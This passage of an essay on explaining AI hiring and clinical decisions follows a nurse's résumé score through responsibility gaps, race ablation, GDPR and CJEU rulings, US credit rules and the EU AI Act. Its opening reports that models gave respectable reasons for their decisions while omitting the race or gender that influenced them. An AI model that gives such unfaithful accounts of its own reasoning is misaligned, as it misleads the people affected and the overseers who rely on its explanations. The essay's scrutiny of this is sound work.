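As evidence about discrimination, a model's explanation of its own decision is usually worse than no explanation. The mistakes in these explanations follow a pattern. In the hiring and clinical experiments, models gave respectable reasons and left out race or gender, so the explanation is likely to fail when the nurse most needs it. It may also persuade her to stop asking, whereas if the hospital gave her no reason, she would at least know that the question was still open. The explanation also gives the hospital a document that looks like a justification.

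The hospital can avoid most of this harm with little effort by testing each reason before forwarding it. If changing the résumé feature named in the reason doesn't affect the score, the hospital should not present that feature as the cause.

### Who has to answer for the score

Several people and organisations each hold part of the explanation. The developer knows how it trained the model, the firm that sells the screening tool wrote the instruction, the hospital chose the cut-off of 70, and the recruiter knows whether she opened the nurse's file. Each can truthfully say that they don't know why the nurse scored 62. When a harm occurs and nobody seems properly answerable for it, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

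Part of this gap exists because knowledge is divided among the hospital, the seller and the developer, and contracts can close that part. The hospital can refuse to buy a tool unless the seller agrees to disclose the instruction, keep a record of each score and announce changes of model. A contract can also require the developer to give the seller its test results. If these records exist, one office can assemble them, so the nurse doesn't have to approach each company in turn.

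The rest of the gap concerns the model's internal causes, which none of them knows. The hospital is still responsible for its decision. An employer who chose nurses by tossing a coin could not explain why it landed on tails, but he would still be responsible for using it. The hospital likewise chose to select interviewees by score. It could have tested the tool, read the files near the cut-off or used another method.

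A small hospital may not be able to test a language model properly, so it would be unfair to give it the whole burden. It would be sensible to assign each duty to whoever can carry it out most easily. The developer and seller would test the model and report its known weaknesses. The hospital would monitor who gets interviews and offer an appeal. Vredenburgh stresses that an explanation is of little use without a way to overturn the decision, and the recruiter who hears the appeal must have the time and authority to disagree with the score.

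European law has closed one version of the gap, in which a credit agency could say that it only calculates scores, while the lender says that it doesn't know how the agency calculates them. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to contract with someone. The agency therefore can't avoid its duties by leaving the final decision to the lender.

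### Race as a source of bias and of clinical information

One response to biased decisions is to remove the model's ability to represent race. Ahsan and Wallace chose not to attempt this for clinical tasks. They argue that complete removal would impose demographic parity, meaning the model would give a positive answer equally often for each racial group. The model might then ignore relevant clinical features associated with race.

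If a condition affects 30 of every 100 patients in one group and 10 of every 100 in another, a model that flags 20 of every 100 in each group satisfies demographic parity. But for every 100 patients in each group, it must miss at least 10 in the first who have the condition and wrongly flag at least 10 in the second who don't.

Removing race from a model need not have such an extreme effect. A model that couldn't represent race could still flag the groups at different rates if their blood pressure differed. But the edit can also remove some of the information about blood pressure. Suppose a toy model represents race along $u = (1, 0)$ and high blood pressure along $p = (0.6, 0.8)$. A patient with high blood pressure has activations $h = (0.6, 0.8)$, so the blood pressure reading $p \cdot h$ is 1. Ablating race changes the activations to $(0, 0.8)$ and lowers the reading to 0.64, a loss of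 more than a third of a legitimate signal.

Whether race itself should count depends on the task. Ahsan and Wallace asked models to find evidence of a condition in one patient's notes, and argue that the answer should come from those notes and not from how common the condition is in the patient's racial group. If a model did use race, they would want its explanation to include that, so a doctor could judge whether it was appropriate.

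The hiring case is simpler because ethnicity is not a qualification for nursing. The hospital loses nothing legitimate if the tool can't use it. But an edit that stops the tool from using ethnicity might also stop it from using related information, such as experience in a foreign health system or fluency in a language that patients speak, so the hospital would still need to check the tool's judgements afterwards.

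Measuring bias is also difficult. An auditor can swap names on résumés without knowing any applicant's ethnicity, but to find out whether real applicants from one group get fewer interviews, she needs to know which group they belong to. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data about ethnicity, religion and health, which can make discrimination harder to detect.

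The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, eases this conflict. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers (the organisations that use those systems) and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. Both the hospital and the firm that sold the tool could therefore use this permission.

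The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including artificial data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The hospital would have to explain why résumés with swapped names were not enough. It might argue that these résumés can't show how the tool responds to the colleges, careers and writing styles of real applicants.

Other parties may not receive or access the sensitive data. Read literally, this makes it difficult for the hospital to give the data to an outside auditor or combine them with another hospital's. The hospital must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends. If the provider then updates the model, the hospital may have to collect the data again. Article 4a permits deployers to look for bias in this way but doesn't require them to.

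### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Lawyers long disputed whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, as *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes. The regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In the Vienna case, the CJEU held that this wording gives people a right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of the result in their case.

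An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The firm would also have had to list scores calculated by the same rule over twelve months, so that the customer could check the answer.

The CJEU, by contrast, said the firm must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used. It said that a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough, but that the complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the firm from explaining it. The Court added that the Austrian court could find it enough for the firm to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

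A general description of inputs and procedure is therefore not enough if it doesn't explain the person's own result. But the judgment doesn't appear to require an explanation of a model's internal causes. With only black-box access, the hospital could change parts of the nurse's résumé, record the scores and report that one more year of ward work would have raised her score from 62 to 71.

Such a report could be true and still leave out something important. A different name might have raised the score to 66, but the hospital didn't try one or chose not to mention it. The nurse can't learn this from the explanation she receives. If a company claims that the missing information is a trade secret or would expose other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that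 generally denied access when trade secrets were at stake.

This right depends on whether the decision was solely automated. The GDPR's introductory text gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. If the hospital's recruiter never opens files that score below 70, she seems to draw strongly on the score, and the nurse has a good argument that the right applies. The nurse's argument is weaker if the recruiter reads every file and sometimes overrules the tool. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* described the proposed GDPR changes that accompanied the AI Omnibus as still under negotiation.

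### Principal reasons in US credit decisions

Vredenburgh notes that US credit law requires lenders to give consumers the "principal reasons" for an adverse decision. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, told lenders they could not use an algorithm if its complexity prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, so it applies whether or not that guidance remains in force.

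This duty requires the lender to identify which factors mattered most, so a list of inputs would not satisfy it. Identifying them is straightforward with a scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments. With a language model, the lender would have to test how each factor affected the decision on the particular application, and the results might not give a clear ranking.

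The nurse's score illustrates the problem, although the credit rules don't cover her. Suppose more ward work alone would raise it from 62 to 66, closing her employment gap alone would raise it to 68, and both together would raise it to 78. If the analyst changes ward work first, it contributes 4 points and the gap 12. If the analyst changes the gap first, it contributes 6 points and ward work 10, so the main reason depends on the order. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving 7 points to ward work and 9 to the gap, but this is a convention for dividing credit and doesn't show how the model works.

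Lenders can therefore give defensible reasons for refusing a loan without understanding a model's internal states, but they can't honestly rely on the model's own explanation unless they test it.

### Article 86 and the delayed AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act fits the nurse's situation better than the GDPR does. It gives people affected by certain high-risk systems the right to have the deployer, here the hospital, explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, the right covers decisions based on an AI system's output even if a person was involved.

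The hospital could explain the system's role by saying that the tool scored each résumé and the recruiter interviewed everyone above 70. The "main elements of the decision" are harder to identify. The hospital might say that the main element was a score of 62, but the nurse would learn almost nothing from that. A useful answer would name the parts of her record that lowered the score, which the hospital could find by changing details in the record and running the tool again. The phrase "main elements" does not clearly require the hospital to explain what inside the model caused the score.

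The date the right takes effect is uncertain. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus then postponed the main rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date for the systems listed in Annex III of the Act is 2 December 2027. These include AI used in employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

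Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the amended text, which postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally it has applied since August 2026. But it gives rights only to people affected by high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part. The nurse could argue that her right already exists, and the hospital could reply that no system counts as high-risk for this purpose until December 2027. The hospital's reading better explains how the provisions fit together, but the wording allows both.

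Even after that date, an older tool may escape the new duties. According to the recitals to the AI Omnibus, the provider of a type and model of system that was lawfully on the market before the deadline may continue to supply it without additional obligations unless its design changes significantly. Replacing the language model inside the screening tool seems to count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether a routine update would.

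The nurse also has to know that a model scored her before she can ask about it. Article 26(11) of the AI Act, which requires telling people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, is among the postponed rules. The GDPR already requires notice, but only for solely automated decisions. If the recruiter reads every file and the hospital is right about Article 86, then until December 2027 the nurse may have no specific right to be told about the tool and no right to an explanation of its role.
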